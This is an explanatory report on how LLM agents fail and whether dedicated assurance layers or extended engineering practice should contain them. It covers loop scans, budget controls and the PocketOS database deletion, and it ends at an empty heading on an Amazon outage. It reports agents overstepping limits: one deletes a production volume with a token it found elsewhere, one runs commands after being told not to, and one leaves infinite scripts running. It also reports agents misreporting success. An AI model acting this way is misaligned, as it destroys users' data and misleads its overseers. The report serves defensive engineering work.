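# Failures of LLM agents: dedicated assurance layers or extended engineering practice

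## What goes wrong with LLM agents, and the two proposed responses

A large language model (LLM) is a system that takes in text and generates text in response. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and maintain computer systems. For this work, agents need permission to do things like change files, query databases and issue refunds. Agents sometimes repeat one step endlessly, delete data that nobody asked them to touch, or report success on a task they failed.

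Engineers disagree about the remedy. Some want a separate component, built for agents, that checks, limits and records what they do. Its advocates call it a "control plane" or an "assurance layer". Others think the permissions, limits, backups, tests and monitoring that engineers have used for decades are enough if properly extended to agents.

### One run, step by step

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) walks through a small job for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The model only produces text, so it cannot open files itself. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, runs the agent loop, calls the tools and keeps the history. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders Codex may write to, and the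 user's request, then sends it to the model.

The model responds with a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run something, in this case the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the request and the output to the history, and sends the longer history back to the model. The model can then request an edit, which the harness carries out in the same way. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, which in Bolin's example is "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." The harness shows the user that message and stops. Engineers call the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results a trace.

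So the run ends because the model wrote a closing message, and nothing in the cycle compares that message with the README. The cycle also sets no limit on how many times it repeats. Bolin remarks that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The tool that runs commands accepts a time limit, but only for a single command. A developer has to add an effective bound, which is a fixed limit on steps, time or money that covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on the model's output.

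In ordinary software, a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. A payment program reads the invoice, checks the total and pays, and a tester can go through its branches one at a time. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines a "workflow" as a system that calls a language model along such a predefined path, and an "agent" as one in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A payment workflow might use a model to read the invoice, but the model could not skip checking the total, whereas an agent could. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps, so nobody can list in advance what the agent will do.

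### Loops, runaway actions, errors in transit and silence

Endless loops are the failure that follows most directly from how agents are designed. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, describes models that stall or repeat work indefinitely with no built-in failure signal, so operators notice only a timeout or an unexplained standstill. The survey *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from working deployments that includes runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. But repetition alone is a poor warning sign. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) examined traces from newer models and found repeated steps in more than half of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and more than half of its failed ones. Stopping an agent whenever it repeats a step would therefore interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. A limit on the whole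 run is cruder but easier to justify.

A runaway action is an action with outside effects that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed, such as dropping a database while fixing a bug. It may be impossible to undo, whereas a loop mostly wastes money and time.

Errors also travel. Many systems divide a task among several agents, and one agent's output becomes another's input. Pathak, in *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models*, gives the example of several agents that review parts of a code change while another agent combines their findings. One reviewer crashes halfway through writing its results to shared memory, the combining agent reads the incomplete record, and the change goes through with its faults. (Pathak's examples are composites of patterns from many deployments, so they illustrate mechanisms and cannot serve as evidence of frequency.)

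Length makes this worse because even small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability *a* and errors are independent, a run of *m* steps succeeds with probability *a^m*. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at Lyzr, which sells agent software, calculate that a model that gets 99% of steps right completes 90.4% of ten-step tasks but only 36.6% of hundred-step tasks. The formula assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Agents see the results of their actions and can repair some mistakes, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

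The last kind is the silent failure, which no alarm or test detects, often because the agent's output looks successful. For example, an agent that misreads its data can still produce a well-written paragraph, without the error message that a crashed program would leave. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, found that erroneous runs often finish without any hard error signal.

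### A catalogue of fourteen failure modes

The most cited failure taxonomy comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which identifies 14 failure modes in three groups. Expert annotators developed the categories by closely studying 150 traces. The conference version reports their agreement as a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled a collection of more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks (software kits for building systems of several agents).

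| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
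| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking nothing or too little; checking wrongly |

An earlier edition, based on some 200 traces, put about 42% of failures in the first group, 37% in the second and 21% in the third, according to figures repeated in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*. The categories deserve more trust than the percentages. Most of the traces come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, which newer models have long since surpassed, and language models are unreliable judges of why a run failed. *MAESTRO* found that several of them could disagree about the cause given identical inputs. Incorrect checking seems to be a serious fault in newer models too. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, it appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed traces and 14% of its successful ones.

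The catalogue covers loops, errors between agents and silent failures well. It has no failure mode for runaway actions, presumably because the systems were working on test tasks where there was little of value to destroy. It also assumes that agents share a process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that when each agent holds its own private context, step repetition, lost history and conversation resets, as Cemri and colleagues define them, do not arise, but new failures appear, such as agents never discovering a useful capability that another agent has.

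Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not eliminate all the failures in their taxonomy, and that good design requires an understanding of organisations. This implies that developers also need to work on the system outside the model. Both camps can cite the study, because the taxonomy does not establish whether developers should add a new component or make better use of existing ones.

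### From routers to agents

The name "control plane" comes from network equipment. A router's control plane works out where traffic should go and maintains the routing table, and its data plane forwards each packet accordingly. Software-defined networking separated the two more sharply, and Haleplidis, in *SDN*, a 2015 document from an internet research group, credits the separation with letting each plane develop faster. Cluster software, which runs programs across many machines, then adopted the idea. Fiddler AI's *The Control Plane for AI Agents* traces this step through Kubernetes, the best-known cluster system, and Istio, which manages traffic between the programs in a cluster. In Istio, a central component sets identity, policy and configuration, and small proxies in the path of every request apply them.

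IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* puts agents in the data plane, where they run tasks and use tools. The control plane above them deploys, monitors and governs them, and applies permissions and policies before their actions run.

Fiddler AI itself identifies a weakness in the comparison. An Istio proxy looks up whether it may allow a connection, but a check on an agent often requires judgement. For example, it may have to decide whether a request leaks customer data, or whether the instruction behind it came from the user or from a malicious web page the agent has just read. No table of rules can settle these questions in advance, and if a second model judges them, it can be wrong. The comparison with routers is much more accurate for rules such as "no deletions in production", which require no judgement.

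Fiddler AI, which sells software in this market, also complains that vendors stretch the phrase to fit whatever they already offer, such as a registry, an identity service or a dashboard. This report uses narrower terms. A *dedicated layer*, or assurance layer, is a separate component, built for agents, that checks, limits or records their actions. *Extended practice* means known engineering methods (permissions, quotas, backups, review, tests, monitoring) that a team adapts to agents without adding a component. An *endpoint control* is a check in the system that receives the action, regardless of who sends it.

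Suppose an agent tries to pay a supplier 50,000 euros. The *execution boundary* is the point between its request and the movement of money, where a proposed action takes effect on the world. A dedicated layer would intercept the request there, compare it with the agent's task and earlier steps, and refuse it. With an endpoint control, the payment service would refuse any transfer above 10,000 euros without a second signature, whether it came from an agent, a script or a clerk. Extended practice would include that control and others, such as giving the agent an account that never holds more than 5,000 euros. Codex already depends on endpoint controls to some degree. Its sandbox, the restricted area in which commands run, covers only its own command tool, and Bolin states that tools from other providers must enforce their own guardrails.

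### The case for a dedicated layer

The best argument for a dedicated layer starts with how agents work: they choose their path at run time, whereas workflow engines, the established tools for long automated jobs, are designed for paths written in advance. Pathak explains that Airflow, one such engine, needs the whole task graph beforehand. If an agent fails inside a task, Airflow reports that the task failed but cannot locate the faulty reasoning step or tool call. Temporal, another engine, handles changing plans better, but it debugs a job by replaying it, which helps little when the model may give a different answer the second time.

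Permission checks can also miss harm that comes from a sequence of allowed actions. An agent may be allowed to read the customer list and to send email, but cause harm by doing one after the other. The database receives a legitimate query and the mail server receives a legitimate message, so only a component that follows the whole run can connect them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checks on each component cannot replace checks on the system.

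A developer can write "never delete production data" into an agent's prompt, and the model will usually comply, but the instruction is only text in its input and nothing forces the model to follow it. Fiddler AI therefore classes such instructions as a mitigation and wants real controls outside the model, where they hold whatever the prompt contains. This reasoning is sound, but it supports using a read-only database account as much as adding a new assurance layer.

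The remaining argument is about scale. IBM describes companies whose departments build agents on different frameworks, with different data and inconsistent rules. If forty agents each have their own copy of a spending rule and the rule changes, somebody will probably miss a copy. IBM reports that 94% of enterprises in a study by its own research institute said this kind of sprawl raises security risk and complexity. IBM sells a solution to this problem, so it is not an ideal source for that figure, but the risk of missing a copy exists whether or not the figure is accurate.

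### The case for extended practice

The other camp first points out that the remedies are old. Timeouts and step limits stop loops. Narrow permissions prevent deletions, and backups reverse them. Pathak says that even the crashed reviewer in the paper's example has a standard fix. Database engineers call the problem a dirty read and prevent it with transactions, which hide unfinished writes from everyone else. Long jobs that fail in the middle can be handled with the saga, a method from 1987 that pairs each step with a compensating step. If step five fails, the compensating steps reverse the first four.

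A new control layer can itself fail. If every action passes through it, an outage either halts all the agents or leaves them unchecked, and a break-in puts the attacker in a strong position. Fiddler AI reports that a popular proxy for connecting programs to remote tool servers had been downloaded 437,000 times before it became known that a critical flaw let attackers run their own code. Anthropic found that the most successful teams it worked with used simple patterns, and it advises adding complexity only where that demonstrably improves results. It was writing about frameworks for building agents, whose extra layers can hide prompts and responses and make faults harder to trace. A control layer that hides prompts and responses would have the same drawback.

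Commercial interest is another reason for suspicion, because a company with a new product gains if customers believe that the problem is new too. This is a reason to want evidence from people with nothing to sell, though it does not refute the vendors' arguments, some of which are good.

The case for extended practice also has a weakness, because it holds that existing practice is enough when applied "properly". After any disaster, its advocates can name an old control that would have prevented it and conclude that practice was adequate. But if competent teams keep omitting the same controls, that is an argument for supplying them in one shared component. Advocates of a layer can defend their position in a similar way, by saying that any layer that failed was missing some function.

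### A preprint that belongs to both camps

Pathak's preprint on the engineering server engrXiv shows that the two sides differ little on some points. Pathak calls the unreliability of agents a software engineering problem, which is the premise of extended practice, but concludes that agents need a new runtime, an execution environment that would do for them what an operating system does for ordinary programs. The runtime would check actions before they run, distinguish kinds of failure, save state for recovery, record why each action happened, enforce resource limits, and report to the monitoring tools operators already use.

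For teams that cannot wait, Pathak lists measures that work with existing tools, including validating every tool response against a fixed format, saving a checkpoint after each tool call, capping the number of steps and asking a human to confirm anything irreversible. Pathak says these make agents good enough for production without a special runtime, but elsewhere calls a similar set of controls only a first step towards one. Pathak also concedes that every extra layer of orchestration adds overhead and points of failure, which may outweigh the benefits for low-stakes internal tools under close human oversight.

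The paper offers no measurements, so it cannot settle which of its two recommendations is right, but it does narrow the disagreement. Both sides want step limits, checks before dangerous actions and good records. They disagree about whether each team should add these to its own systems or whether one shared component should provide them, much as Kubernetes replaced the home-made scripts that teams had used to manage their clusters.

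### Three questions for any case

One way to test whether an agent's failure is new in kind is to ask whether an ordinary script, or a careless employee with the same access, could have caused the same damage in the same way.

One question to ask about an agent failure is whether a known practice, properly applied, would have stopped it. "Properly" must mean a specific control that the team could have had in place beforehand, such as a limit of fifty steps or a backup on a separate account, because otherwise the answer is always yes.

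A dedicated layer might have caught a pattern that no endpoint control could detect, such as access to the customer list followed by the email. Or it might have enforced the same rule as the database in a different place.

Whether a failure is new does not determine whether it needs a new remedy. An agent that deletes a database because it misread an error message has failed in a fairly new way, but an ordinary backup still restores the data. A forgotten spending limit is an old problem, but a firm with several hundred agents may have no practical way to keep the limit consistent across them except through a shared layer.

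## Endless loops: a scan of 6,549 agent projects

Endless loops are one of the few agent failures that researchers can look for in source code before any agent has failed. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 GitHub projects for what they call "infinite agentic loops". They define such a loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly or state-growing actions and no effective limit stops it. A feedback path is a route through the program that returns to where it began, for example from the model to a tool and back. Costly actions are mostly calls to models or paid services. State-growing actions add to data carried into the next round, usually the message history.

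Every agent contains a feedback path, so the definition depends almost entirely on what counts as an effective bound.

### An exit but no bound

Hou and colleagues illustrate this with bisheng, a project whose code includes a wrapper for models from the company Moonshot. The wrapper sends the message history to the model and reads the `finish_reason` field in the response. If the value is "tool_calls", the model has requested a tool, and the wrapper calls the model again. When the tool is web search, the wrapper first adds the request and a tool message to the history, so each call sends more text than the one before.

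This loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool, which probably happens after a few searches in most runs. But a vague question or a string of useless search results could lead the model to keep requesting tools, and the wrapper sets no limit on tool calls, rounds or time. It does contain a `break`, the Python instruction for leaving a loop, but this exits only the inner loop that goes through the requested tools. If the model requests a tool other than web search, the wrapper returns to the top of the outer loop and sends the same history again. A counter that ended the outer loop after twenty rounds would be an effective limit.

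The popular frameworks for building agents already offer such counters. LangChain and CrewAI limit iterations, LangGraph has a recursion limit, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its turn limit. Developers leave these out, disable them or attach them to the wrong part of the path. The last mistake is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent may take ten turns, and a second model sends poor answers back for another attempt. The ten-turn limit resets with each attempt, and nothing limits the number of attempts.

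### How the analyser works

Hou and colleagues built a tool, IAL-SCAN, that analyzes a project's code without running it. Simply searching the code for loops would not have been enough, because most loops are harmless and many agent loops do not look like loops in the source. In LangGraph, for instance, a developer registers steps and the connections between them, and the framework itself runs the loop.

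IAL-SCAN first translates each project into a common representation. It parses the Python files and records which code calls a model or a tool, what controls repetition, what state persists between rounds, and which exits and limits exist. Built-in descriptions of eight frameworks let it represent the same behaviour in the same way across them. In bisheng's wrapper, it marks the model call as high-cost and the addition to the history as growing state, and records that the loop condition depends on model or tool output.

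It then joins these facts into a graph of how execution can pass from one to another. It searches the graph for groups of nodes that can all reach each other, because execution can circulate in such a group indefinitely. It drops groups that no agent can enter, groups that do nothing costly, and familiar harmless cases such as code that pages through a list of results.

For each remaining group, IAL-SCAN identifies what decides whether to continue and checks whether a limit covers the whole path. It counts a framework's default limit, but not a disabled limit or one that applies only to an inner call. The exit in bisheng's wrapper stays in the graph, but the tool does not treat it as a bound.

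Finally, a language model (GPT-5.5 in the main experiment) reads an excerpt of the code around each candidate and can propose dropping it, for example because the loop occurs only in test code. The model cannot add findings, and the tool accepts a proposal only if the excerpt supports it and the earlier analysis does not contradict it.

### What the scan found

The projects were Python applications with at least one GitHub star, totaling 33.4 million lines of code. The static analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the model cut these to 74. Two authors inspected all 74 and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six had a limit that the tool could not trace, such as a default of three iterations.

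| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation among agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycle without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages re-entering the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through a runner, delegated agent or evaluator | 5 | 4 |

An assistant published by NVIDIA has a fault of the second kind. If the model returns an empty response, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on retries. A project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until a parser accepts the result. The code discards the parser's error messages, so the model gets no feedback to help it correct a repeated formatting mistake.

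Unlimited retries are an old programming mistake, and the standard remedy is to limit the number of attempts. The agent version is slightly harder to notice. In LiteRAG, the model service may return a valid response every time, so a monitor that counts failed requests would show nothing wrong.

All 68 failures lack a strong bound because the reviewers confirmed a case only if they found no such bound. The other causes, which overlap, are more useful to a developer. Tool results controlled the retry in 28 cases, the model decided when to finish in 26, and an exit was missing in 23. The reviewers confirmed cases by inspecting code, so the 68 are places where an agent could run without limit, and some may never do so in practice.

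### How far to trust the numbers

The tool's precision depends heavily on its knowledge of the frameworks. When Hou and colleagues removed that knowledge, alerts rose from 74 to 276, of which 215 were false. Without the final pruning, the tool would have reported all 340 candidates.

They also credit the check on bounds with finding more real failures, since the tool found only 60 of the 68 without it. This evidence is weak, because two further runs of the complete tool found 64 and 60. The static analysis produced the same 340 candidates every time, so the variation comes from the pruning model. Other models did worse, with DeepSeek V4 Pro keeping 54 of the 68 failures and GPT-5.4 mini keeping 41. A team using such a scanner would benefit from reviewing the unpruned list at least once.

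The study compared IAL-SCAN with two simpler methods on the 264 projects that had candidates. Codex, asked to review each whole project, found 50 of the 68 failures among 140 alerts and used about 34 times as many tokens per project as IAL-SCAN (tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text). A model that read files one at a time found 23 among 183 alerts. The 68 are the failures IAL-SCAN found, so the comparison cannot show any that it missed. The simpler methods also worked under tight limits. Codex had three minutes per project and hit the time limit or an error in 75 projects, and the file-by-file method read at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file.

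The 91.9% is the share of alarms that were correct. The study does not measure how many loops the tool missed. A review of 239 places that only the simpler methods had flagged found seven real loops, but those methods did not cover the other 6,285 projects. The 47 affected projects, 0.7% of the total, are therefore a minimum, not an estimate of how common the fault is.

The study also leaves out loops that can be recognized only from the meaning of the agent's actions. A research agent might rephrase the same search two hundred times and learn nothing new. If its code has a limit of 300 steps, the scanner correctly reports no fault, but the user still pays for the searches. Detecting such a loop requires judging whether the agent is making progress, and repetition is a poor guide to that, as the traces in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* showed.

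### Why a fixed limit works

Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. An analyser can still determine this for many particular programs, but doing so for agents is difficult because their next step depends on model output that nobody can derive from the source code. Watching an agent run cannot show that it will never stop, because even after 10,000 steps it might stop at the next one.

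The claim "This agent never takes more than 50 steps" is much easier to check. The harness increases a counter before each model call and blocks the fifty-first. A reviewer can confirm this without knowing anything about the model or the task, and a test can confirm it with a fake model that always requests another tool call.

The counter has to be in the harness. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal resource limits for agents, cites an experiment in which models often exceeded token budgets given in the prompt when those budgets were tight. The harness also needs a time limit, because a tool call that hangs will keep the agent on the same step forever. Neither limit ensures that the work is correct. An agent that stops at step 50 may leave a file half edited, so the harness should report the early stop and save the agent's work.

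It is hard to choose the limit. Useful jobs can take hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin noted about Codex, so a limit of 20 would interrupt them. But a limit of 500 permits much more waste than its size suggests.

### What a loop costs

Suppose the first model call sends 5,000 tokens, and each later call sends 1,000 more because the history has grown. Call number *k* then sends 5,000 + 1,000(*k* − 1) tokens, and *n* calls together send 5,000*n* + 500*n*(*n* − 1). At $2 per million input tokens the totals are:

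| Calls | Tokens in last call | Total input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24,000 | 290,000 | $0.58 |
| 50 | 54,000 | 1,475,000 | $2.95 |
| 100 | 104,000 | 5,450,000 | $10.90 |
| 500 | 504,000 | 127,250,000 | $254.50 |

Twenty-five times as many calls cost 439 times as much, because the provider charges for the whole history again with each call. The figures exclude the model's output, which would raise the bill, and the caching discount providers give on recently processed text, which would lower it.

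If the harness cuts the history back to 5,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000, the cost of the 500 calls falls to about $51, and from then on the bill grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls. But this also removes an accidental safeguard, because the loop can now go on indefinitely. If the history were never shortened, a model that accepts a million tokens would reject call 997, after about $1,000 of spending.

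A step limit therefore controls spending only loosely, so a developer who wants to cap the bill also needs a dollar limit. Khan (2026) points out in *Token Budgets* that a spending cap limits the loss even if the agent never halts. To enforce the cap, the harness must estimate the cost of each call before sending it and refuse the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. The estimate has to be cautious, and Khan's default version sets aside four to six times the actual cost. The estimate is also unreliable for models with billable hidden reasoning, which can exceed the output limit the developer sets.

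Khan used the public issue trackers of 21 software projects to collect 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. The full catalogue has 110 entries, including feature requests and acknowledged gaps. Retry loops account for 27 of the 110, although two raters agreed only moderately on how to sort the entries by cause. Khan searched for projects with budget problems, so the catalogue shows that these failures recur but not how common they are.

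In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, describes how a Codex agent on his home computer kept reviewing the same data while he was travelling in Europe. OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than twenty times, for a total of just under $500. The explanation that the agent took its prompt "too literally" came from Codex itself, so it is weak evidence of what caused the loop. Albergotti had never set a limit on automatic top-ups, and he recommends that readers set one.

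Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a larger but less well-documented bill. In a case study by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, an accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges. Mandiant's client is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the story. If the figures are right, the agent made more than four calls a second at roughly $3.30 each, too fast for anyone reading a daily cost report to intervene. A limit of 100 calls would have held the loss to about $330.

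### Loops in a live deployment

The scan shows where loops could occur, while Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to cause them in *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 testing agents that ran continuously on their own virtual machines, with email, a chat server and unrestricted access to the command line. The looping tests followed a false alarm in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one down. The owner later learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

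The researchers then made four deliberate attempts to cause a loop. In the mildest, someone other than its owner asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped. In another, Ash and a second agent, Flux, were to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison, but the exchange ended after about six minutes.

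The other two attempts succeeded. In one, a researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. In the other, Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file. It started two background scripts, both infinite loops, and announced "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten files, Ash said this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop, but it left both scripts running.

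Most of the limits discussed so far would not have stopped these loops. The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, which cost 12 cents at the price in the table above, so it would not have reached any sensible spending cap. A step limit on each run would also have failed if every incoming message started a new run and reset the counter. An effective limit would have to cover the whole conversation, for example by allowing twenty automatic replies before a person must write something.

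The background scripts are harder to catch from inside the harness, because the agent's run had ended and the scripts did not need the model. The operating system can still stop them. An administrator can give every process an agent starts a maximum lifetime, run each job in a container that ends with the job, or set an expiry date on scheduled jobs. Administrators did all this long before agents existed for human users, who also forget scripts they have left running.

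The researchers made only a few attempts and designed them to produce loops, so the results don't measure how often loops arise when no one is trying to cause them. But they show that an ordinary chat message from someone without authority over the agent can start one. Shapira and colleagues also cite earlier work in which prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) caused endless action loops more than 80% of the time.

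### One budget for many agents

When a company runs many agents, its total spending can get too high even if each agent enforces its own limit. Forty agents with a daily limit of $50 each can spend $2,000 a day, and no single agent tracks the total. *What is an LLM control plane?*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, argues that a central component should track spending across users and sessions and refuse new requests once the total reaches a threshold. The post proposes that the same component also handle routing and audit records, and Mozilla.ai is building such a product. According to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, the security company Forcepoint wants budgets for each access key, user and team. One of its researchers adds that security teams rarely watch billing and finance departments rarely review how agents work.

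The obvious alternative is an endpoint control, a limit that the provider enforces on the whole account. Khan recommends this for companies that use only one provider, since faulty client code cannot bypass it. Such a cap needs up-to-date usage data, though. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent that was given full access to an Amazon cloud account to scan a hobbyist network. The agent chose five large servers, then repeatedly reapplied its setup template, creating duplicates each time. Its operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894. Amazon's budget alerts rely on billing data that can lag by 24 hours.

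InfoQ concludes that the operator needed no new tools. Amazon already lets customers forbid expensive types of server, and its activity log records the creation of a server within minutes. This is a strong example for extended practice, because these controls are triggered by the creation of a server rather than by the bill. They do not help a company that buys from three model providers, which needs its own shared counter of spending because no provider can see what the other two have charged.

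If two agents share a budget counter and check it at the same moment, both may see $1 remaining and both may spend it. When Khan ran agents in parallel, those sharing a simple counter exceeded their budget in all 30 runs. With a lock, which makes one agent wait while another updates the balance, they never did. Four lines of Python were enough for a single agent. For agents spread over several machines, Khan recommends a distributed quota service, which large websites already use.

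Delegation complicates this further, because an agent may pass part of its budget to others. *Agent Contracts* requires the budgets of these child agents to fit within the parent's. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that, under such a rule and some assumptions about the system, total use stays within the original budget however often the agents retry. This holds because each retry draws on the same parent budget as the first attempt.

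Lost or late messages can still cause spending to exceed the budget. Suppose a parent has $10 and gives $4 to a child, which then fails to respond in time. The parent takes the $4 back and spends the full $10 elsewhere. If the child was only slow, its $4 charge arrives afterwards and the total is $14. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) identifies this double spending and proposes a ledger that also covers charges whose outcome is still uncertain. A team can avoid the problem more simply by holding a timed-out budget until the provider confirms what it charged, though this leaves some money idle.

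## Destructive actions: the PocketOS deletion and the Amazon Kiro outage

A spending cap limits what a loop can cost, but it won't stop one cheap command from deleting a database. In April 2026 an agent sent such a command to the company hosting the data of PocketOS, a small firm that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental businesses. Four months earlier, an agent at Amazon had reportedly deleted a working system to rebuild it. The people involved have published statements about both incidents, but these disagree on some points.

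### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on 25 April, the day after the deletion, when he still believed that most of the data was lost. He describes a routine job for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, where developers try out changes away from the production system that customers use, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

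To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that a server checks to determine the caller's permissions. It found one in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, a volume ID and the command `volumeDelete`. The API required no confirmation, so the request deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

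When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an action generates a plausible account from the history it has been given, and that account may not match what produced the action. The command is much better evidence, and Railway confirms it by printing the same request in its own statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

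The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive commands in git, the standard tool for recording versions of code, unless the user requested them. The rule's literal wording does not cover a request to a hosting company. A broader rule might not have helped. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed that failure to a bug in a mode that should have restricted the agent to reading.

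### What the token allowed

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it carries every permission.

Railway disputes the general claim. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access. An account token gives access to everything in the account, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project, which can be narrowed to one environment. OAuth gives outside applications only the permissions a user grants. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

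This reply does not fully answer Crane's complaint. As Abdelwahab describes them, account, workspace and project tokens limit where the holder can act, but not what the holder can do there. A token confined to staging could not have deleted production data, but PocketOS presumably needed to manage the domains of its production services. A project token for production might still have let the agent delete the production volume. For this job, PocketOS would have needed a token that could change domains but not delete volumes. Crane asks for tokens of this kind, which customers could limit by operation as well as by environment.

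### Where the backups were

Crane thought that the backups had been deleted along with the database. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself and warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

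Railway had another copy. According to Abdelwahab, it keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's request had set off a cascading delete, which removes whatever is attached to the deleted item, so the backups looked unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

Leib (2026) reports for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Railway restored the data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion and within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connected with Crane. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab says which copy Railway used.

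The half-hour figure is accurate but makes the recovery seem faster than it was. Crane publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Most of the harm to the rental firms therefore came from the delay, when a usable copy existed but the people who needed it did not know about it.

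### What Railway changed

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion. The agent's API call deleted the volume immediately because it used what Cooper calls a legacy endpoint, which lacked the delay. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. It has promised only to review how customers choose tokens.

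Cooper also promoted a product named Guardrails, which lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members. Abdelwahab lists the two policies available at the time. One restricts public web domains and the other public network proxies, so neither would have stopped the deletion.

Railway would prefer agents to use its MCP server (the Model Context Protocol is a standard way to offer tools to agents). The server gives agents short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools, and Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". At most, this is true of agents that use the server. The agent at PocketOS found an old token on the disk and called the API directly, and another agent could do the same. The 48-hour delay is a better safeguard because Railway now applies it at the API, regardless of who calls or how they got the token. This endpoint control would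 protect PocketOS equally well from a faulty script.

Crane blames the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it makes them safe. But he mostly demands ordinary controls at the hosting company: narrower tokens, backups stored away from the data, published recovery times, and a confirmation step that the agent cannot complete, such as a text message. He also wants vendors to enforce limits in the API, the token system and the deletion code instead of relying on prompts. A company could meet all these demands without a component built for agents.

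### The outage at Amazon

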